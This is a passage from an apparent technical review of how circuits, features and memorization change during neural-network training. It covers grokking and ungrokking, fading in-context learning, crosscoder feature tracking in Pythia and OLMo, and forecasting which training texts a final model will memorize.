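Grokking also requires the calculating circuit to develop more slowly than the other circuit. In a simulation where both developed equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss instead of after a delay.

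Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every additional sum, while a calculating circuit can handle new sums without any more. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient. They tested this by training networks on all the sums until they generalized perfectly, then continuing the training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy.

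Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six of them ended up with middling test accuracy. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of steps before generalizing fully. A network whose test accuracy has levelled off partway may therefore have reached its final state or may still go on to generalize.

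If this explanation is right, a cheaper copy of a model, trained repeatedly on too little data, could keep the memorizing solution however long it trains. The explanation is incomplete, though, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization.

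### Which frequencies win, and when they settle

The circuit also keeps changing after test accuracy jumps. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 59, using 32 seeds for each task. Truong described each network's circuit by how strongly each frequency appeared in its representations of the numbers, and compared this profile with the network's final one.

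After the jump in accuracy, half of the remaining change took a median of 350 steps, and 90% took a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps. A network saved as soon as it generalized would have the final algorithm but an unfinished version of the circuit.

No two seeds ended with the same circuit by this measure. The average similarity between seeds was only 0.18 to 0.20, where 1 means identical profiles, and no pair reached 0.9. The profile covers only the number representations, so it is a rough substitute for comparing whole circuits. Still, the low similarity suggests that researchers can't use the key frequencies from one run to calculate restricted loss in another.

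Truong's main experiment shows that a run starts to favour particular frequencies before accuracy jumps. Truong took two networks that had not yet grokked, combined the length of one's weight vector with the direction of the other's, and continued training. In all 40 combinations, the final circuit was closer to that of the run that had supplied the direction. Using a random direction at the same angle from the original had almost no such effect.

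Truong gradually rotated one network's direction towards another's, then resumed training from each point. Networks with large weights, still far from grokking, switched to the other run's circuit after 24–44% of the rotation, while those with small weights, close to grokking, switched only after 64–89%. Checkpoints close to grokking thus seem harder to divert from their final circuit. But because the experiment transferred the whole direction at once, it doesn't show how to read the winning frequencies from an early checkpoint.

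### In-context learning that peaks and fades

Grokking replaces a memorizing solution with a general one. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the opposite change. They gave a 12-layer transformer prompts of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth. Each character had the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching image in the prompt or recall it from training.

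Singh and colleagues tested whether the network was using the prompt by randomly relabeling two characters as 0 and 1 in each prompt. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The network's accuracy rose well above that and then declined, although the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the network slowly got better at labeling characters with no matching image in the prompt.

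Chan and colleagues used the same setting in an earlier study but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning looked permanent. Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long.

They then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent effect | similar |
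| Wider network | higher | slower |
| More characters | higher | slower |
| More images of each character | higher, up to a point | faster |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | much later | slower |
| Extreme differences in how common characters are | never appears | none to observe |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | still appears | none in the time tested |

When Singh and colleagues made the penalty too strong, in-context learning faded again. Penalizing only the attention layers did not prevent the decline, but penalizing only the MLPs or only the image encoder reduced it. Earlier work suggests that MLPs store much of what a transformer remembers, so Singh and colleagues think that in-context learning fades because it competes with memory. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains the penalty's effect, because copying from the prompt works for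 any character, whereas memory needs extra weight for each one.

### The same heads in a different algorithm

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze piece by piece. The network had two attention layers and no MLPs, and each prompt contained two labeled images followed by the one to label.

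The final network chose the label it had learned for a character in training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Suppose that during training character X always had label 24 and character Y always had label 25. A test prompt swaps them, labeling X as 25 and Y as 24, and then presents X for the network to label. A network that copies the label from the matching image would answer 25. The final network answered 24, the label it had learned for X, which appeared in the prompt attached to Y. When the training label was missing from the prompt, the network's accuracy was barely above chance.

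Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, with copying dominant at first and the memory-based method later. To find out which part of the network had changed, the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints. Earlier checkpoints whose second layer had already formed behaved almost as before when given the final second layer. When the researchers fixed the first layer at one checkpoint, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that point. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

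The second-layer heads were induction heads during the early period, and the later algorithm used them almost unchanged. This is the reverse of what happened in the name-prediction circuit, where the heads changed but the algorithm stayed the same. A list of important second-layer heads made during the early period would have remained accurate, but an explanation of the algorithm they were part of would not.

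The two methods also help each other. When the training data allowed only copying from the prompt, the network took a long time to learn anything. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a finished network, even though the finished network had ended up using that layer for the memory-based method. Training on data that allowed only the memory-based method also produced a useful second layer between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. After that, the layer had apparently become too specialized.

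Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction with a toy loss function, which in simplified form is

loss = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α*C*.

*E*₁ is the error of copying from the prompt, *E*₂ is the error of the slower, memory-based method, and *C* penalizes keeping the first-layer parts of both. The two methods share their remaining parts, so progress on one helps the other. If copying becomes perfect, *E*₁ is zero but the loss still contains μ*E*₂, so the network keeps improving the memory-based method, and *C* then removes copying. If μ is zero, the network can't reduce the loss any further once copying is perfect, so copying stays.

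The researchers used this model to work out a way to prevent the fading. Copying from the prompt is at a disadvantage because the matching image shows the same character in different handwriting. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning lasted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network.

### When a general solution lasts

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar replacement in a task with known ideal solutions. Each prompt gives a network pairs of *y* and **x**, where *y* = **t** · **x** plus noise, and **t** and **x** are vectors of eight numbers. The network must predict the next *y* from its **x**. For each prompt, the researchers drew **t** from a fixed list of *M* vectors, which they call tasks.

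One solution is to memorize the list and average its entries, giving more weight to those that fit the points so far. The other is ridge regression, which estimates **t** from the points alone:

**t̂** = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

Here *X* and *Y* hold the points seen so far, σ² is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose each task has a single slope, the list contains only slopes of 1 and 3, and the points lie on a line of slope 5. With enough points, the memorizing solution's estimate approaches 3, while ridge regression's approaches 5. Ridge regression does better on new tasks, although the memorizing solution does better on the training tasks.

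Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with *M* from 1 to 32,768, and also with an unlimited supply of tasks:

| Number of tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | goes straight to the memorizing solution |
| 6 or 8 | moves partly towards ridge regression, then memorizes |
| 16 to 128 | approaches ridge regression, then memorizes |
| 182 or 256 | ends between the two |
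| 362 or more | reaches ridge regression and stays there |

A network trained on 128 tasks and one trained on 362 can therefore look much alike partway through training and still finish with different solutions. Analysing the early mechanism more carefully might not distinguish them, because the difference is in the training data.

Carroll and colleagues explain the replacement as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics that gives a solution a score of approximately *n*ℓ + λ log *n* after *n* samples, where lower is better. Here ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity described in the previous section. The first term grows faster, so accuracy eventually matters more than simplicity. If the memorizing solution's loss is lower by 0.01 but its coefficient is higher by 10, ridge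 regression has the lower score until *n* reaches about 9,100. With more tasks, memorizing them improves accuracy less and requires more complexity, so the switch comes later.

Carroll and colleagues' estimates mostly followed this pattern. As *M* increased, the memorizing solution's coefficient rose above that of ridge regression at about the value of *M* where the temporary ridge solution began to appear. But the theory describes Bayesian inference rather than gradient descent, and it predicts that every network trained on a finite list of tasks should eventually memorize the list. They could not explain why networks trained on 362 or more tasks never started to memorize them. This form of the trade-off also doesn't cover grokking, because grokking ends with the simpler solution.

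*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume networks prefer to generalize early in training. Its analysis treats the general solution as approximately the memorizing solution without its finer terms. A network that is only learning to fit its training tasks would then pass through the general solution before it finishes fitting them.

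### How far this applies to language models

Language-model pretraining mostly lacks the conditions for textbook grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network saw the same few thousand sums up to 40,000 times each, while a language model sees most of its text about once. When they gave their networks enough different sums, the delay before generalization disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. A sharp switch also needs one group of circuits that is inefficient but learned quickly and another that is efficient but learned slowly, with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues add that a language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

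Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a weaker form of grokking across ten checkpoints of OLMoE. They grouped texts by when the model's loss on them became low and stable, then matched each group to similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for material the model learned later. They found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalize.

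This is weak evidence for grokking. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so a jump in each group's accuracy is partly a product of the grouping. They also acknowledge that a low loss on text the model has not yet seen is not memorization in the usual sense. Their observations of the model's internals are more useful here. The model's routing kept changing after the loss on a text had levelled off, with its choices of experts for different texts becoming more alike.

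The clearest replacement in language models trained on ordinary text involves a narrow grammatical rule. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested it with prompts such as "Sue cried because", where the next pronoun should be *she*. By step 925, the model preferred *she* to *he* in 94% of such cases. By step 3,500 it almost never did, though the data had not changed. It still got "Tom cried because" right every time, so it was defaulting to *he*, the more common pronoun overall. The training loss showed no sign of the change.

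The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which *she* often follows a girl's name, but in none of the runs on web text. To test whether this frequency was the cause, Li and Sreedhar changed *she* to *he* after girls' names in TinyStories. When they changed every case, the rule did not survive in any of the three runs. They did the same for the choice between *a* and *an*, and accuracy fell steadily from 96% to zero as they corrupted more examples. Adding *she* sentences to web text did not restore the pronoun rule, even at three times their density in TinyStories.

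The pronoun rule appeared early in every Pythia model that Li and Sreedhar tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It later collapsed in the smaller models, most deeply in the smallest, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Of the 42 predictions Li and Sreedhar registered in advance, 22 came true, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. The failures included their attempt to predict how much evidence a model needs to keep a rule. A rule's frequency in the training data can help warn that it may collapse, but these results don't yet give a usable threshold.

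In-context learning has not shown a comparable one-way decline in large language models. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that natural text may protect it, because text contains very many different words, most of them rare. Both properties slowed the fading in their experiments, although they did not test language models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), two OLMo-2 models could copy a repeated label from the prompt at their first tested checkpoints, at 21 and 42 billion tokens, and could still do so at about 4 trillion. The smaller model built on this early ability between 315 and 839 billion tokens, when it largely stopped giving a label if no label in the prompt was repeated.

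Some in-context skills are still improving late in training. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts at the end of its first training stage (3.9 trillion tokens), and the released model did so on 69%. The data mixture changed between the two, so the extra training may not have caused the improvement.

Large models, however, go back and forth during training between following the prompt and following memorized patterns. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examines this in OLMo 3 and in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models. It uses classification examples with reversed labels, so that a positive review is labelled "negative", much like the swapped characters in the two-layer network. From one checkpoint to another, the models alternated between using the reversed labels and reverting to the usual ones. Across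 the study's tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model generalized better at 4.5 trillion tokens than at 4.9 trillion. Even a late checkpoint can therefore show either behaviour, and a researcher would need several neighbouring checkpoints to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

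## Features tracked across checkpoints

Unlike an attention head, a feature has no fixed place in the weight arrays. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilding each of the model's activations from a few of them. Feature 1067 in a dictionary fitted early in training does not correspond to feature 1067 in one fitted at the end.

Matching features across checkpoints by direction or meaning is unreliable. Xu and colleagues, who followed features through Pythia's training, point out that two early features can merge and that a feature can change its meaning. Each fit also yields only some of the directions that would explain the activations about equally well, so even two dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint differ. If an early feature has no match in the final dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the final fit may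 have yielded other directions.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Let **x** be a model's activations at one layer for one token. A sparse autoencoder computes the strength of each feature and rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

**f** = ReLU(*E***x** + **p**)

**x̂** = *D***f** + **q**

Here **f** lists the feature strengths, **x̂** is the reconstruction, *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices, and **p** and **q** are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize, on average over many tokens,

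loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The vector **d**ᵢ is column *i* of *D*, the direction of feature *i*, and ‖**d**ᵢ‖ is its length, or decoder norm. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the decoder norm in the second term, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every **d**ᵢ.

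A crosscoder applies the same idea to several checkpoints at once. Researchers feed the same text to every checkpoint *t* and fit

**f** = ReLU(Σₜ *E*ₜ**x**ₜ + **p**)

**x̂**ₜ = *D*ₜ**f** + **q**ₜ

loss = Σₜ ‖**x**ₜ − **x̂**ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖**d**ᵢₜ‖

The subscript *t* marks activations, matrices, offsets and directions that belong to one checkpoint. The strengths **f** have no *t* because all checkpoints share them. Feature *i* therefore keeps the same number at every checkpoint, but its direction **d**ᵢₜ can change.

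The decoder norms can show when the feature forms. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on the word *vans*, and its decoder norm is 0 at step 256, 0.5 at step 1,000 and 1.5 at step 5,000. It then adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 3 to the reconstructions at those steps. If the model at step 256 doesn't represent the feature, a larger norm there would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so fitting shrinks the norm towards zero.

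### When features appear in Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for the 160M model and 32,768 for the 6.9B model. Their crosscoders replace the simple penalty above with one that grows little for strong activations, and they set weak activations to zero.

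Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000 (0.7% of the way through training) and peaked at various later times.

Features usually lasted once they formed. Ge and colleagues counted the checkpoints at which a feature's decoder norm exceeded 0.3, and most of the later-forming features exceeded it at more than 60% of them. That percentage understates how long these features lasted, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come at or after step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and exceeded the threshold at 20 checkpoints was present at all but one of the checkpoints from then on.

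The directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those just after the turn. A detector built from a direction at step 512 would therefore be almost useless later, while one built at step 5,000 is more likely to keep working.

Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns simpler statistics, namely how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss falls quickly until it approaches the lowest loss that those statistics allow, and features form after that. The crosscoder's features took up fewer of the available dimensions just before the turning point and more afterwards, eventually about 70% in Pythia 160M. Ge and colleagues interpret the drop as features left over from initialization being squeezed together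 to make room for new ones.

Simpler features tended to appear earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 of the later-forming features for complexity, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites varied contexts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each feature's peak. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so a feature's complexity is a weak predictor of when it will appear.

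The order was clearer for features that Ge and colleagues identified by rule in the 6.9B model. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens occurs again, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia's induction heads form much earlier, around step 1,000. The heads may provide a general copying mechanism long before the middle layer develops separate features for particular repeated patterns, though Ge and colleagues did not test this. Either way, we can't use the step at which a head forms to date a related feature.

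The features that contributed most to a single task also changed during training. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in Pythia 160M. Features for phrases such as *near the desk*, and for the ends of such phrases, appeared later, and three of these were each the main contributor to the right verb at different points in training. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance at each checkpoint.

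### Features that change after accuracy levels off

Decoder norms show when a feature is present, but not whether the model uses it for a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) dated features by their effect on subject-verb agreement. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual BLOOM 1B. They chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations.

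They first define an error score for a sentence, *m* = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(right verb). The indirect effect of a feature at checkpoint *t*, IEₜ, is the rise in *m* when the feature's strength is set to zero. A positive value means that the feature was helping. Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so they estimate the effect by averaging the slope of *m* at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. The relative indirect effect is then

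RelIEₜ = |IEₜ| / Σₛ |IEₛ|

where *s* runs over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder.

Feature 1067 in Pythia 1B responds to the word ending *-ans*, as in *vans*. Its relative indirect effects, which are shares of its combined effect across three checkpoints, are 0.53 at 1 billion tokens, 0.33 at 4 billion tokens and 0.15 at the final checkpoint (they sum to 1.01 because of rounding). Its effect at the final checkpoint is about 28% of its effect at the first.

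The three shares don't measure how important the feature is, since effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 give the same shares as effects ten times as large. They are also computed from absolute values, so a feature that went from helping to hurting could have the same shares as one that helped throughout.

Other features in the same crosscoder had very different histories:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | Final |
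|---|---|---|---|
| The ending *-ists* | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun *woman* | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as *reactions* | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia 1B's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level until the end of training. But the features behind it kept changing. Someone who studied the model at 4 billion tokens would have found a compound-noun feature that later stopped mattering, and would have missed a preposition feature that mattered almost only at the end.

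The late preposition feature fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the same model's main agreement head came to read part of the subject's number from the preposition. The *woman* feature mattered early, faded and partly returned, so comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have made it seem to matter throughout training.

Bayazit and colleagues describe a general move from features for particular tokens to features for grammatical classes, but their own lists show a looser tendency. Of the seven features specific to OLMo's last checkpoint, three respond to line breaks and two have no interpretation. In BLOOM, five of the six features specific to the last checkpoint have no interpretation. BLOOM's languages did come to share more of their ten most important features between 55 and 341 billion training tokens, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. The increase in sharing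 was clearest for languages written in the Latin script and weaker for Hindi and Arabic.

The shares for the earliest checkpoint, at one billion tokens, need particular care because a feature can start to affect the output later than it forms. That checkpoint corresponds to Pythia's step 512, when, according to Yao and colleagues, the models still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a probe at the same step could read the subject's number almost perfectly from the last hidden state of Pythia 6.9B, although the model's own choice of verb was at chance. The final matrix that turns hidden states into logits was still developing.

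### Meaning settles before direction

Xu and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to the checkpoints of Pythia 410M one at a time, rather than all together. They fitted the first to the untrained model using 300 million tokens, then started each later autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, through to the end of training. Each later fit needed only 5 or 15 million tokens, and a feature kept the same number from one checkpoint to the next.

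Xu and colleagues found token-level features, which respond to one word, such as *century*, already in the untrained network. Concept-level features came later. One responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", which concern user authentication in different ways. In the paper's examples, concept-level features were forming between steps 5,000 and 11,000, roughly 3–8% of the way through training.

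The score for a feature's formation is based on the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activated the feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. At each earlier checkpoint, the score is the average similarity between the model's activations for those tokens minus the average for random tokens. Token-level features usually scored high from the start, while concept-level features started low and rose gradually before levelling off.

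Some features kept responding to the same word but in fewer senses. One responded early on to *firm* in every sense, including a firm threat and a landscape design firm. By the final checkpoint, it responded to *firm* only in the sense of a company. If a researcher had labelled it "the word *firm*" at the start, that label would have been too broad by the end.

The features' directions kept drifting after their meanings formed and settled only late in training. Xu and colleagues saw the same general pattern in two other Pythia sizes and in two GPT-2 models. If a feature's final direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its early one, where 1 means identical, a monitor that still measures along the early direction picks up 60% of the feature's signal, mixed with signals from any other features that now lie partly along it.

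Xu and colleagues emphasize gradual formation, whereas Ge and colleagues report a sharp turn around step 1,000. These findings concern different properties, since tokens can slowly become more alike in the model's activations while the direction they share changes abruptly. The timing of the turn may be specific to Pythia. He and colleagues found that Pythia's output matrix reorganized between steps 512 and 1,600. In OLMo-2 7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000 and was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

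### Transfer backwards and forwards

A crosscoder can't show whether a dictionary from an early checkpoint would work on the finished model, because it is fitted to both. A researcher could test this by fitting a dictionary to the early checkpoint alone and applying it unchanged to the finished model.

He et al. tested whether dictionaries fitted to the fully trained Pythia 160M also describe its earlier checkpoints. The dictionaries were autoencoders fitted to the rows of the output matrix rather than to activations. Each row holds the weights for one token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the product of its row and the last hidden state. Depending on their size, the dictionaries accounted for 76–96% of the variation in the final model's rows, but they failed on the early checkpoints. A dictionary fitted jointly to 32 checkpoints worked on both early and late ones.

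That experiment tests backward transfer, from the end of training to the beginning. A researcher with only an early checkpoint needs forward transfer, and one doesn't imply the other. If the early model has features A, B and C and the final model has only A and B, the final dictionary fails on the early model because it lacks C, but the early dictionary works on the final model. If training adds C instead of removing it, the outcomes are reversed.

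Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested transfer forwards, but with a translation step. They used three Pythia models, OLMo 1B and three models trained to fill in masked words, with eight checkpoints and six layers of each. Instead of sparse autoencoders, they used four older ways of breaking activations into components, such as singular value decomposition. The procedure was as follows:

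1. They broke down the activations of an earlier checkpoint and those of the final one separately.
2. They trained a linear map, plus a constant, from the strengths of the early components to those of the final components on the same text.
3. They kept a limited selection of the early components, translated them with the map, and rebuilt the final model's activations from the result.
4. They put the rebuilt activations into the final model and measured how its predictions changed.

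The median loss of accuracy was 2.7 percentage points. Selecting components from the same checkpoint specifically to preserve its predictions gave a loss of 0.8 points, with far fewer components. The early components therefore appear to include much of what the final model uses to make its predictions.

Other results weaken that conclusion. The error in the rebuilt activations was 1.006, on a scale where replacing every activation with the average scores 1, so the translation preserved the predictions without reproducing the activations. With two of the four methods, translating the final checkpoint into itself usually disturbed the predictions more than translating the earliest checkpoint did. If the score mainly measured continuity between checkpoints, translating the final checkpoint should have disturbed them much less. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may succeed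 partly because the map is flexible.

The map also requires the final model's activations, so someone who doesn't have them yet can't use it. Xu and colleagues' chain is closer to what that person needs, because it moves forwards and can run alongside training. Starting each dictionary from the previous one cut the data needed to at most a twentieth of the usual amount. But each dictionary still needed refitting, and the result concerns neighbouring checkpoints rather than a jump from 2% of training to the end. None of these studies applied an early activation dictionary unchanged to the final model, though the drift of feature directions is a good reason to expect losses if someone did. The section on the last stages of training covers whether a dictionary fitted to a base model works after post-training.

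### What the fitting procedure can add or hide

Dictionaries depend on the random numbers used to fit them, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. It affects findings about single features more than findings about whole populations of them. When He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia's output matrices, the main reorganization fell in the same window of steps for 20 of them and in an adjacent window for the other. But the shares of features that faded, persisted or emerged late varied with the dictionary's size and the strength of its penalty.

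Bayazit and colleagues' separate crosscoders allow a rough check on single features. In the one fitted to three checkpoints, the *-ans* feature had effects of 0.53 at 1 billion tokens and 0.33 at 4 billion, so 38% of its combined effect at those two checkpoints came at the second. A crosscoder fitted to only those two checkpoints contained a matching feature with a share of 37%. The shares agreed less well for *-ists* (48% and 37%) and *woman* (15% and 28%). The features recurred, but their shares varied enough between crosscoders that a difference of 10 points means little.

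An untrained network can also yield features that look meaningful. It gives each token its own random starting vector, so a direction that responds only to *century* exists before the model has learned anything. An interpretable feature at an early checkpoint is therefore evidence of learning only if the untrained network lacks it. Ge et al. and Xu et al. both included the untrained network, so they could separate features present from the start from those that formed later. He et al. also ran their probes on the untrained network, and on the prompt's tokens alone. Measuring a feature's effect on a task the model can perform further reduces the risk of mistaking an untrained feature for a learned one.

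In a shared dictionary, all the checkpoints contribute to the common strengths **f**, so a late checkpoint helps determine when a feature is active in an early one. Suppose the early model recognizes only the word *vans* and the final model recognizes plural nouns in general. A shared plural-noun feature would be active on *vans* and would help rebuild the early activations, so its early decoder norm could be well above zero. This would wrongly suggest that the general feature had existed all along in a weaker form.

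Ge and colleagues checked their decoder norms by training probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when each feature was active. Probe error tended to be lower where the decoder norm was higher (average correlation −0.87), which shows that the norms track how easily a feature can be read from each checkpoint. This result doesn't fully rule out the *vans* problem, since a probe could also partly succeed by recognizing *vans*. They also fitted a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint and found that the crosscoder rebuilt the activations about as well with a similar number of active features, so sharing features across checkpoints did not noticeably worsen the fit.

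Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates of feature effects by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time. Relative indirect effects ranked features by checkpoint in nearly the same order as removal did, with average correlations of 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. Relative decoder norms matched removal less closely, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. Relative indirect effects are therefore the better way to date features when the question is about a particular task.

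But their crosscoder described the final model least accurately. Replacing Pythia's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training. With an increase of 0.54, the model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability. The crosscoder's features therefore leave out part of what the final model computes.

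A shared dictionary can also hide features. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24% of the features were strong early in training and then decayed. In another dictionary for the same model, fitted to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, only 0.02% did. The main dictionary's features still showed the decay when He and colleagues looked only at steps from 256 onwards. A study can therefore miss features that disappear if it leaves out checkpoints from the first few hundred steps.

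Xu and colleagues' chain favours continuity for a different reason, because each autoencoder inherits its features from the one before. As a control, they ran the chain in reverse, starting from the final checkpoint. Concept-level features again became better formed during training, and directions again approached their final values, so the fitting order did not produce the overall pattern. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training. Tracking became unstable around that point, and they could follow features reliably only from later checkpoints.

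## Memorized text and facts: can an early checkpoint predict the final model?

Almost every page of training text contains examples from which a model can learn to copy and to make verbs agree, but a phone number or the name of a film's director may appear in only a handful of documents. Memorized text also allows a stricter test than circuits or features do. A researcher can list the training texts that a checkpoint repeats word for word, then measure how well that list predicts which texts the final model repeats.

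### Forecasting which texts a model will memorize

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) ran this test on Pythia in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. The sequence counted as memorized only if the next 32 tokens all matched the original.

The target was the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. The predictors were earlier checkpoints of that model and smaller, fully trained Pythia models. Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized sequences that the final model also memorizes. Recall is the share of the final model's memorized sequences that the predictor also memorizes.

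| Predictor | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Pythia 410M, fully trained | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| Pythia 1B, fully trained | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| Pythia 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| Pythia 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
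| Pythia 12B after 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| Pythia 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Pythia 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Pythia 12B after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The compute shares follow from the usual estimate that training compute is proportional to parameter count times token count.

After 23 million sequences, or about 47 billion tokens, the 12B checkpoint predicts which sequences the final model will memorize with a recall of 0.500 and a precision of 0.918. If the final model memorizes 1,000 sequences from some collection, this recall means that the checkpoint has already memorized 500 of them. The precision means that the checkpoint has memorized about 545 sequences in total, so about 45 are false alarms that the final model does not memorize.

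Biderman and colleagues considered an engineer who wants to keep a model from memorizing a small part of its training data, such as personal records. If the prediction is a false alarm, the engineer throws away a cheap trial model that was fine. If the prediction misses memorization, the engineer pays for the full run and gets a model that can leak the records. The engineer can therefore tolerate low precision but not low recall.

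An early checkpoint's failure to reproduce a sequence is only weak evidence that the final model won't memorize it. The final 12B model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences. If that rate applies to the sequences the engineer is worried about, one that the 16% checkpoint fails to reproduce still has about a 0.8% chance of being memorized by the end, so the test only halves the risk. The same result at the 86% checkpoint lowers the risk to about 0.14%, but by then most of the training budget has been spent.

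### A smaller model or an earlier checkpoint?

Training the 6.9B model fully takes about as much compute as training the 12B model on 85 million sequences. The 6.9B model has higher recall, 0.795 against 0.711, but slightly lower precision. Smaller models have a larger advantage elsewhere in the table. Pythia 1B matches the recall of the earliest 12B checkpoint with half the compute, and Pythia 2.8B does the same for the 12B checkpoint after 65 million sequences.

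Biderman and colleagues found that this ordering depends on the compute budget. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, larger models stopped early predicted better than smaller ones trained for longer. Between about 1% and 10%, size made no difference. Above 10%, the smallest model that could use up the budget was the best predictor. They recommend training such a model and putting the sensitive text near the start of its data.

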